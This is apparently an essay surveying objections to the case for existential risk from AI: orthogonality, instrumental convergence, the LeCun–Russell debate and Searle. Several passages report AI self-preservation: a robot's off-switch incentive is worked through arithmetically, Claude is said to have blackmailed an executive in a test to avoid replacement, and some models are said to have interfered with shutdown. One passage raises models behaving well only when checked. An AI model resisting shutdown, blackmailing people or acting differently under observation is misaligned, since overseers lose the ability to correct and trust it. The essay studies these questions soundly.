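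Another complaint is that catastrophe could come by several independent routes, not just a single chain of steps. Harms mentions people using an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, one rogue machine among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human control. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Assuming complete independence is too generous, because all the routes might require someone to build a superintelligence first. If that step has an 80% chance and is the only one they share, and each route's overall chance stays at 33%, the combined chance falls to about 64%, still nearly double that of a single route.

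Yudkowsky also thinks people choose middling probabilities out of caution, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any event look improbable. Someone who puts 80% on each of five steps that deserve 95% will arrive at 33% when the right answer is 77%. Harms shows that the same method can also make an event look probable. If we give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable, we get a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century.

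The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that he had explicitly assumed the failure of the earlier stages each time. He added that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply at all. Both warnings are fair, but the dispute is about whether the blogger's individual estimates are right, which cannot be settled by arithmetic. Bostrom's conclusion is easier to defend than a detailed scenario because he claimed only that catastrophe was plausible, and a 33% chance would be enough for that. A story in which one machine hides its intentions, escapes and then kills everyone in a particular way must be less probable than the general claim that people could lose control.

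### The Terminator in the newspapers

Newspapers made the charge of science fiction easier to believe. According to the Royal Society report, the Terminator was "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discussed AI safety. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, not a count of articles, and says that the coverage still needed systematic study.

The report attributes the habit partly to money and time. Journalists short of both use familiar pictures, and film-makers prefer projects that resemble past successes. Films also need roles that actors can play, so they tend to show intelligent machines as artificial people. The pictures vary by country. In Japan the usual figure is Doraemon, a podgy and friendly blue robot cat.

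Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. People hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then have no need of one another. They also hope that AI will give them power over others but fear that it will turn against them, which is the only one of the four fears that much resembles Bostrom's.

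Journalists applied the imagery to the authors themselves. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015) was an interview with Bostrom. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher* used a new Terminator film to introduce a warning from Russell, and announced that "great robot overlords" were coming to enslave us, "or at least, enfeeble us". Even Bostrom's publisher, Oxford University Press, mentioned a Terminator film in the opening sentence of *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014).

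AI coverage was generally less gloomy than these examples suggest. Earlier studies cited in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* (2020) found more positive coverage than negative. A large study of global media, cited in *The guarded engagement loop* (2026), found that most headlines about AI were neutral, and that more of the rest were negative than positive.

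The books' authors and their allies disliked science-fiction imagery. Bostrom told The New Yorker that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied the field. Tegmark, in an interview for the Otago Daily Times' *Smarter than us*, said that Hollywood "has got us worrying about the wrong thing", meaning machines that become conscious and evil. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, describes researchers rolling their eyes at headlines about the rise of the robots and the armed, evil-looking robot that usually accompanies them.

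Sceptics complained about the same pictures for the opposite reason. In BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019), Yoshua Bengio and other researchers worried that the films would make people afraid of something unrealistic. Lawrence said he assumed stories with Terminator stills were clickbait. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wanted journalists to show the cubicles where people develop AI. The BBC illustrated the article with a Terminator and ended it by asking whether readers would have clicked on it without a killer robot.

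A forum writer called skluug, who defends the books' argument, thinks its supporters deny too strongly that it resembles science fiction. In the first Terminator film, the computer network Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. In the second, it fights back when they try to shut it down. HAL, too, turns on its crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it thinks this would endanger the mission. These motives are close to what Bostrom meant by instrumental convergence. The writer concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the war between people and machines is far too even for a real superintelligence. But a supporter who insists that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes a machine that resists being switched off, will probably confuse the audience.

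## Anthropomorphism: why would a machine want power?

Many critics think people find HAL and Skynet believable because they project human nature onto machines. Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits or motives to something without evidence that it has them.

1. Natural selection gave people, and some other animals, a drive to survive and to dominate rivals.
2. Intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not supply any goals itself.
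3. Machines get their goals from designers, not from natural selection.
4. So even a very intelligent machine will not seek power unless somebody builds it to.

Bostrom agrees with the second line, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis. He disputes the last step, which follows only if natural selection and deliberate design are the only sources of power-seeking. Instrumental convergence would be another, since a machine might seek power as a means to some ordinary goal.

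### The argument from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of the objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science published an adapted extract as *We’re told to fear robots*. He thinks the fear rests on "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". Jets fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. In people, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, because evolution is competitive. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, the blobby creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

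The shmoos illustrate the orthogonality thesis well, but they do not refute instrumental convergence. Even a shmoo, which wants to be eaten, would have a reason to avoid any accident that might prevent that from happening.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

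The animals are good evidence that intelligence and dominance don't always go together. They are weaker evidence about machines, because something other than evolution might also produce a survival instinct. Alex Turner, a researcher who was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, made this point in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He misnamed the fallacy, which logicians call denying the antecedent, but he was right that the inference is invalid. A kinder reading is that Zador and LeCun were shifting the burden of proof. If machines lack the only known cause of a survival instinct, people who still expect them to have one should explain where it would come from.

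In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker considered the instrumental explanation and denied that every complex system has to work towards its own survival. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. But Bostrom's claim was about systems that plan, and he did not claim that survival is part of the definition of intelligence. The phone does not plan, so it is not a counterexample. The bee's behaviour is what we would expect if dying served its goal better than living.

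Supporters of Pinker's argument also accept an exception to it. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, a more recent defence of the same position from Human Progress, agrees that machines would probably become ruthless if people left them to compete and reproduce without supervision. Dan Hendrycks, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, thinks competition between developers already amounts to natural selection. The Human Progress article argues that it is more like breeding domestic animals, since developers choose which systems to keep and usually prefer obedient ones.

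### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook on 26 September 2019, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. A forum writer later published the discussion as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The discussion began when a commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never directly addressed the instrumental argument. Olds wrote that a machine whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would stop it from making money.

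Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell called this conclusion "a simple mathematical observation" and described the example as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and collects rewards along the way.

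The arithmetic is easy to see in a milder version where the robot can only disable its own off-switch. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, the probability that someone switches the robot off first is *p*, and disabling the switch reduces the payoff by *e*, perhaps because it takes time.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*.
- If it disables the switch, its reward is 1 − *e*.

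The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* is greater than *e*. If the chance of shutdown is 5% and disabling the switch subtracts 0.01, the robot can expect 0.95 by leaving the switch alone and 0.99 by disabling it. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation. If disabling the switch subtracted 0.10 instead, the same robot would do better to leave it alone. In Russell's version, pressing the button subtracts nothing, so any chance of shutdown is enough to make disabling the switch the better choice.

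### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them goals without safeguards. He gave five reasons not to worry:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would include safeguards in its objective.
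- They would also keep a way of adding new ones, much as education and laws reshape what people want.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first reason is correct for a task that definitely ends, but less reassuring if the machine can never be quite sure it has finished, as with Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. The last two concern whether people could win a fight with a machine, and leave open whether it would have a reason to start one.

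The second reason changes the arithmetic. If the designers subtract a penalty *L* when the robot disables its switch, disabling it is worth 1 − *e* − *L*, so the robot gains by doing so only if *p* is greater than *e* + *L*. With the earlier numbers and a penalty of 0.5, the expected value is 0.49 for disabling the switch and still 0.95 for leaving it alone. A penalty of 1 or more would always be enough to remove the incentive, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

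A penalty of 1 would be enough for coffee. But if the task were worth 1,000, a 5% chance of shutdown would reduce the robot's expected reward by 50, and the penalty would make little difference. Designers therefore have to set the penalty according to the most valuable task.

Russell's main objection was the one he usually makes to fixed objectives, that designers would have to foresee everything that needs a penalty. He argues in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that nobody can. Richard Mallah made much the same point in the Facebook discussion, and added that there are strong economic pressures to sell AI before it is safe enough.

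Zador denied that killing people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to be safe from retaliation would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off-switch. He compared killing people to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador may well be right that killing is an unlikely solution. But with the forcefield he unintentionally gave a good example of a solution that a penalty for injuring people would not rule out, because it injures no one.

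LeCun compared the worry to predicting deaths from cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why people would build machines that did not share their values, though she agreed that getting machines to share them was still a research problem. Russell answered that people build such machines all the time, and gave the example of social-media software that maximises clicks.

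LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point. Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, which meant its capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

The episode partly supports both LeCun and Russell, since it shows that engineers choose bad objectives and that they can replace them. But Facebook's software had no means of stopping its engineers from replacing its objective, so the episode is weak evidence about machines that could resist correction. LeCun's third safeguard, adding new terms later, works only if the machine does not interfere, and Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to interfere.

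LeCun gave a better reply near the end, pointing out that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and the system then carried out its task without reference to that objective, so it could not find new strategies for achieving it. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but it is less true of current AI agents, which people use for multi-step tasks and sometimes connect to their email.

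By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be easy to update. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change. Yoshua Bengio, who did most of the mediating, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but Russell would not. Bengio also worried that as machines and organisations became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

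Turner did not think the participants had changed their minds much. He thought they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power would be the best way for a machine to achieve its objectives, given what we believe those objectives might be.

### From useful to pursued

The coffee robot's behaviour depends on the assumptions that it maximises expected reward, values nothing except coffee, understands what the switch does, and can easily disable it. Many real systems do not fit this description. The Human Progress writer points out that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate, even though it cannot win without power. The program considers only moves on the board, which do not include pulling the plug.

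The same writer recommends giving machines goals that apply only while they are running and that remain subject to further instructions. Designers could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the machine's reward to zero. In the coffee example, this would act as a penalty of 1, and the penalty would grow with the value of the task, which solves the problem of scale. But the rule would still have to cover every form of resistance, including ones its designers had not thought of.

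Turner and his colleagues tried to make the argument more general in 2021 by considering a wide range of possible reward functions instead of one robot. They aimed to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open, as the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Shutdown closes off nearly all of a machine's options. But designers do not choose reward functions at random, so what is true of most possible ones may not be true of those they choose. Turner himself credited Zador and LeCun with raising a good question: if people choose the objective, why must they choose one that rewards seeking power?

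Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to pursue something useful if that would mean sacrificing some of those goals.

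An argument for catastrophe must also show that machines would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad imagines a machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals are not quite what people would want, but that is no reason to expect it to take over the world. To do that, it would have to care much too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the loss.

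Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. The fourth premise the books share is only that power is useful for most goals, so it survives his criticism, but it cannot support a prediction of disaster on its own. His bank example also depends on scruples he already has. Machines will need something that restrains them in the same way, and Bostrom worried that designers would fail to provide it.

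### Bored, lazy and wise machines

Critics can anthropomorphize too, as Wilks did when he speculated that a superintelligence might worship its makers. People who expect a superintelligent machine to get bored with paperclips, or to become wise enough to give them up, are also assuming that it will develop as a thoughtful person might. Cegłowski suggested that such a machine might be lazy, like a brilliant roommate he once had.

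Pinker has joked that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the desire to conquer. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence always brings a lust for power. But the Human Progress writer, who quotes the joke approvingly, concedes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and do not let other people tamper with their goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation and protecting one's goals from change as instrumental goals.

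LeCun's orangutan example has a similar weakness. He argued in the Facebook discussion that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. The example shows that a fairly intelligent animal can live without seeking dominance, but it doesn't establish why, and orangutans may have little to gain from dominance.

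Defenders also rely on evolved creatures when it helps their case. The comparison with gorillas, which Bostrom and Russell both make, is reasonable as a point about power, because people threaten gorillas without hating them. It is weaker evidence of what machines will do with their power, because people clear forests for food, money and comfort, which evolution helped make them want.

A reader raised a related problem with Bostrom in a public Q&A on Reddit in 2014. If a bear wrote a book about superbears, the reader suggested, it would imagine them as larger and stronger, with bigger claws, and would never think of a human being. A chimpanzee philosopher might imagine wonderful sticks for catching ants, without realising that superchimpanzees might not want to eat ants. The reader asked why Bostrom's guesses about superintelligence should be any better.

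In *Science AMA Series*, Bostrom admitted that our ideas about superintelligence could be, and even likely were, "very naive". He thought people should do their best without being overconfident, avoid building their current misconceptions into a superintelligence, and leave room for "moral growth".

Another participant thought the analogy was odd, because bears cannot reason about superbears at all. Alexander Graham Bell would have struggled to imagine a smartphone, but not for lack of intelligence. The original questioner replied that people may be able to see that a higher level of intelligence exists without seeing what lies beyond it.

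The superbear question is a good reason to distrust detailed descriptions of what a superintelligence would want, including reassuring ones. It is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence. The chimpanzee philosopher would be wrong about the ants but right to predict that superchimpanzees would want land, since people have cleared a great deal of chimpanzee forest for reasons unrelated to ants.

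### Do trained systems resist shutdown?

Researchers can now draw on the behavior of real AI models, as well as on animals and imaginary robots. In one simulation, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, played an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email. It found messages revealing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude then threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

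The Human Progress writer describes the test but is not alarmed by it, because language models are very good at continuing stories and every detail of this one pointed towards blackmail. Sympathetic colleagues even talked about the replacement as though a friend were being executed. On this view, Claude was playing a role it had learned from human writing, not trying to survive. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind similarly argues that such behaviour depends heavily on context and is not an inherent property of the models.

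When the essay appeared in Human Progress's newsletter, a reader cited a study in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. The writer replied that the same models comply when their instructions are worded or prioritized differently. Role-play seemed to the writer a better explanation than a lasting desire to stay alive, which would not depend on such changes.

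This reply counts against a survival instinct, which Russell never proposed. His robot disables its off switch only when being shut down would stop it from fetching the coffee. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts that resistance to shutdown will vary with the situation. The writer suggests that the models in the study were trying to complete their task, which is close to Russell's explanation.

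Researchers could help separate the two accounts with an experiment that keeps the story the same and changes only whether shutdown would prevent the model from finishing its task. If the model resisted more when shutdown threatened the task, that would support Russell's account. If its resistance depended mostly on how dramatic the story was, role-play would be the better explanation, though both accounts could be true of the same model.

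People also disagree about whether "motive" is the right word for what these systems have. The Human Progress writer thinks even saying a model "suspects" something is too anthropomorphic. Some philosophers would add that a real motive requires consciousness. But we can predict a chess program's moves by describing it as trying to win, without settling what goes on inside it. The Human Progress writer accepts that role-play can have the same effects as deception, and advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

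## Would a superintelligent machine pursue a foolish goal?

Many readers find Bostrom's paperclip machine absurd because it excels at everything except recognizing that its goal is stupid. Their objection has three steps.

1. A machine able to defeat humanity would have to understand people very well.
2. It would therefore know that its makers did not want it to turn the world into paperclips.
3. Knowing this, it would not do it.

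Bostrom's defenders accept the first two steps but reject the third, because knowing what people want is different from caring about it. For example, a car salesman on commission may learn within ten minutes that a customer needs a small second-hand car and cannot afford anything better. He may also learn that she worries about her children's safety, and use that to sell her a large new one. Understanding her better would probably help him sell her even more.

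The salesman example shows that understanding can exist without caring, but not that it usually does. Most salesmen have some scruples, and the dealer could pay this one for satisfying customers instead of for making sales. Critics who defend the third step therefore argue either that high intelligence produces scruples or that designers could easily add them.

### Does intelligence include values?

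Russell had imagined a climate-control machine that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, replied that such a machine could not be generally intelligent. She thinks human intelligence is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would likewise develop its objectives along with its other abilities by living in human society, and its common sense and values would restrain it. She admitted she could not prove that general intelligence needs all these human traits.

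"Common sense" can mean knowing that people die without food or caring that they do. Russell's machine needs to know this to carry out its plan, but it could know it without caring. Mitchell's view would not remove the control problem either. If nobody can simply insert a machine's objectives, its makers have less control over what those objectives become. Growing up in human society would not guarantee good ones, since some people who grow up in it start wars.

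*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to support a similar view. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both serve survival and growth, so the paper calls a complete separation between them highly unrealistic. But an animal's values serve that animal, so its intelligence and values can fit together very well and still harm others, as they do when a tiger hunts deer.

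Neil Lawrence called Bostrom's machine a "savant idiot", a gifted intelligence that does one thing very stupidly. He thought this contradicted the idea of a superintelligence, which is supposed to be better than people in every way. In his view, values are part of human intelligence because they restrain extreme behaviour, and restraint is sensible when nobody can predict the future precisely. He particularly criticised the example of the machine that keeps using up resources to check its paperclips, arguing that an intelligent agent unsure of the outcome should save its energy and wait.

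This would be good advice for a machine that had to pay for its energy, but Bostrom's machine has no other use for the energy. Caution also protects whatever the cautious agent values. A paperclip machine might put off attacking people because failure would mean fewer paperclips, but not out of concern for the people.

Lawrence drew a better argument from his experience of building machine-learning systems. Most of them have an objective function, a formula that scores their performance during training, but he denied that this was much like a final goal. A program that learns to label photographs adjusts itself to make fewer errors on its training examples, but it does not then try to reduce errors elsewhere in the world. Lawrence conceded that the rewards in reinforcement learning come closer to final goals, though they usually apply to one task.

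The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles endlessly because this scores points. Dung takes this as some evidence that skill and goals are independent in current AI. He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could give a machine the very wide abilities of a superintelligence, and whether systems trained in other ways have goals at all. If only a narrow range of goals could produce such abilities, Lawrence and Mitchell might be right.

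### Is ethics hard to teach?

Bostrom pointed out that a programmer who wants a machine to value happiness must define happiness, ultimately in terms of operations on a computer's memory. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replied that the same reasoning would make computer vision look hopeless, yet Bostrom assumed that AI would solve vision. Davis thought that understanding contemporary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that Bostrom's superintelligence would need that understanding anyway to manipulate people, because seeming completely amoral would put it at a great disadvantage. Davis could not see why it would be technically difficult to get a machine that understood human morality to follow it.

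Davis suggested giving the machine a list of admirable people, now dead, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead because a machine could manipulate the living into changing their minds. He offered this only as a minimum standard, which would rule out killing or enslaving everyone. He accepted that it required AI with a very powerful understanding of people, but said Bostrom's solutions did too.

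Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. He objected that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite or easy to build, and never claimed that it would make a machine omnipotent. The objection is fair about "easy", but Davis had qualified the other two claims. He wrote of "virtual omnipotence" and added in a footnote that the size of the universe might limit intelligence.

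Bensinger's main reply was that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He also explained why AI might not master vision and ethics at the same time. Researchers can easily check whether a program is getting better at recognising objects, but people disagree about ethics, so progress there is harder to measure. A system can also fail at ethics without being any less powerful. Finally, a blind AI that was good enough at research could solve vision for its makers, but they could safely leave ethics to an AI only if they already had reason to trust its answers.

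Bensinger thought Davis's list raised a problem of timing. If programmers write the rule before the machine is very intelligent, and the admirable person is Gandhi, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves and may do it badly. If they wait until the machine can work out what Gandhi would have wanted, they need some other safeguard in the meantime. Bensinger still found the idea interesting, and noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie a machine's values to something at a fixed time so that the machine could not alter it.

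### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. They think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has been given. If the two premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion does not follow.

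Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Existing programs play better than any person and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, the improved program would have to look beyond the board and realise, for instance, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People can do this, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is to have fun and lets the child win.

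Cannon posted the argument on the forum LessWrong and invited readers to find mistakes. In the discussion, titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the authors said they interpret the orthogonality thesis to mean that the machine cannot consider whether pleasure is better than pain. A reader objected that the thesis does not say this, and that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

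Olle Häggström, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* warmly, developed the same reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would judge any alternative by that same goal and so would usually keep it. There are exceptions. A paperclip machine would agree to become a conservationist if a more powerful machine offered it a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy it otherwise. Häggström's nearest human parallel to the usual case is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next dose, knowing what he is doing to her.

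Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He would be wrong if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out.

Philosophers call the last of these conditions moral internalism, and Dung doubts that it would help. Internalists hold that someone who says "killing is wrong" but is unmoved has not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so if a machine wrote excellent papers on ethics and then killed everyone, an internalist could say only that it had not sincerely made the judgements in them. In the 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral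 truth and about 41% towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks people who believe in objective moral truth are more likely to reject internalism, which would make the figure lower.

Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare people. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure, and Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity kept the Milky Way. Davis had the same fear and said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out ethics for itself.

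These replies defend only the possibility of a superintelligence with a terrible goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who have established this possibility then talk as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. Dung reports a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to moral considerations may be connected to learning to respond to facts, so that highly intelligent systems would tend to learn both. This is weaker than claiming that intelligence guarantees good values, and much harder to refute with an imaginary paperclip machine. But Dung's distinction applies here too, because a system might become very good at moral reasoning and still not be motivated by it.

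### Petersen's ethical superintelligence

The most ambitious defence of the third step tries to derive ethics from premises that Bostrom accepts. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) begins by pointing out that even the paperclip goal is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

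Petersen thinks a superintelligent machine would work out its goal by looking for the most coherent fit among its possible goals and its beliefs about the world. Its goals would also have to be coherent over time, since a machine whose future self had different goals would be working against itself. But software can copy and divide itself, so no sharp line separates a machine's future self from its descendants, and it would treat them all as parts of one continuing project. Petersen extends this project back to the people who designed the machine, and the machine would learn its own goal partly from theirs. Since no sharp line separates the designers' goals from everyone else's, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethics is.

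The premise about the designers is the weak one. A machine has a reason to give its own goals to its descendants, which can go on achieving them, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of its predecessors, whose plans may be of no use to it. Children often know exactly what their parents hoped for and do something else. The premise would be more plausible if designers built a machine to treat their intentions as evidence of its goal, as Russell recommends, but then the machine's ethics would come from its design and not from intelligence alone.

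Petersen also allows that programmers might give the machine a simpler goal, specifying the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip so exactly that nothing was left to learn. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and remarks that this is hardly a triumph by philosophical standards.

### What language models change

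Davis was right that machines could understand what people value, which seemed doubtful in 2014. Current language models can explain why turning people into paperclips would be wrong, and can guess well what Gandhi would have said about it. They learned about Gandhi, and about human values, from an enormous amount of text, so nobody had to define him in terms of a computer's memory. This removes much of the first half of Bensinger's timing problem, because the understanding came before superintelligence.

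Getting a model to act on that understanding takes further training. Developers usually reward a model for answers that people prefer, much as a car dealer might pay salesmen according to customer surveys. The salesmen would probably treat customers better, but they might also learn to be charming while customers filled in the survey.

Claude's blackmail of the fictional executive in Anthropic's simulation shows the difference between understanding and conduct. Claude will say that blackmail is wrong if a user asks, and most of the people on any list like Davis's would have seriously disapproved of it. Davis's rule concerns what a machine does, so Claude broke it even if it was only playing a role.

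Bensinger's worry that ethical failures go uncorrected seems too pessimistic for commercial products. A chatbot that insults or cheats its users is bad for business, so developers have a strong reason to correct the failures that customers notice. This incentive helps much less with a model that behaves well whenever it detects that somebody is likely to check.

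## Can a machine without consciousness be a threat?

Pinker and LeCun doubted that a machine would want power, and Mitchell doubted that an intelligent one would pursue a foolish goal. The philosopher John Searle objected more radically that a computer does not want anything at all. Searle, a Berkeley professor who died in September 2025 (Quillette, *Do Androids Dream?*, 2025), criticized artificial intelligence for more than thirty years. His review "What Your Computer Can't Know", in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, covered both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford.

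### Searle's argument

Searle's objection depends on intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather. Hopes, fears and perceptions have intentionality too, so the word covers much more than intentions.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce intentionality. His best-known illustration is the Chinese room, which he described again for Scientific American in 1990. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. When people outside hand in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules, matching symbols by their shapes, and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything, because a computer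 also handles symbols according to rules.

Searle's review of Bostrom relied more on a later argument that distinguishes two kinds of fact. Observer-independent facts hold whatever anyone thinks, and The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives mountains and molecules as examples. Observer-relative facts, such as those about money and marriage, exist only because conscious beings treat things in a certain way. That a piece of paper is a ten-pound note is a fact and not just an opinion, but it is a fact only because people agree to treat such paper as money.

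In his case against Bostrom, Searle argued that computation by machines is observer-relative. When he added 2 and 2, the addition really took place in his mind, but when his pocket calculator did it, the only observer-independent events were changes in electrical states. Those changes count as addition because somebody can interpret them that way.

1. A machine computes only relative to a conscious observer who can interpret it as computing.
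2. So a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own.
3. A malicious machine is a danger only if its malice is real.
4. So superintelligent computers will not set out on their own to destroy us.

Searle conceded that people could easily program robots to kill every human in sight. He also accepted that someone might one day build an artificial brain, perhaps from different materials. It would have to do what a brain does, just as an artificial heart has to pump blood and not merely simulate pumping on a computer.

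The review delighted some readers. The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote to the magazine that it exposed confusions in "an enormous amount of contemporary talk" about computation (McGinn 2014). Peter Levine, who studies civic life at Tufts University, concluded in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs.

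### Does computation need an observer?

Searle defended the first premise by arguing that nothing is a symbol until somebody interprets it. On a loose definition of computation, almost any complicated object runs almost any program, because someone could match the object's changing states to the program's steps. Preston explains in a paper on the argument that Searle accepted that a stricter definition might avoid this result, but thought symbols would still depend on an interpreter.

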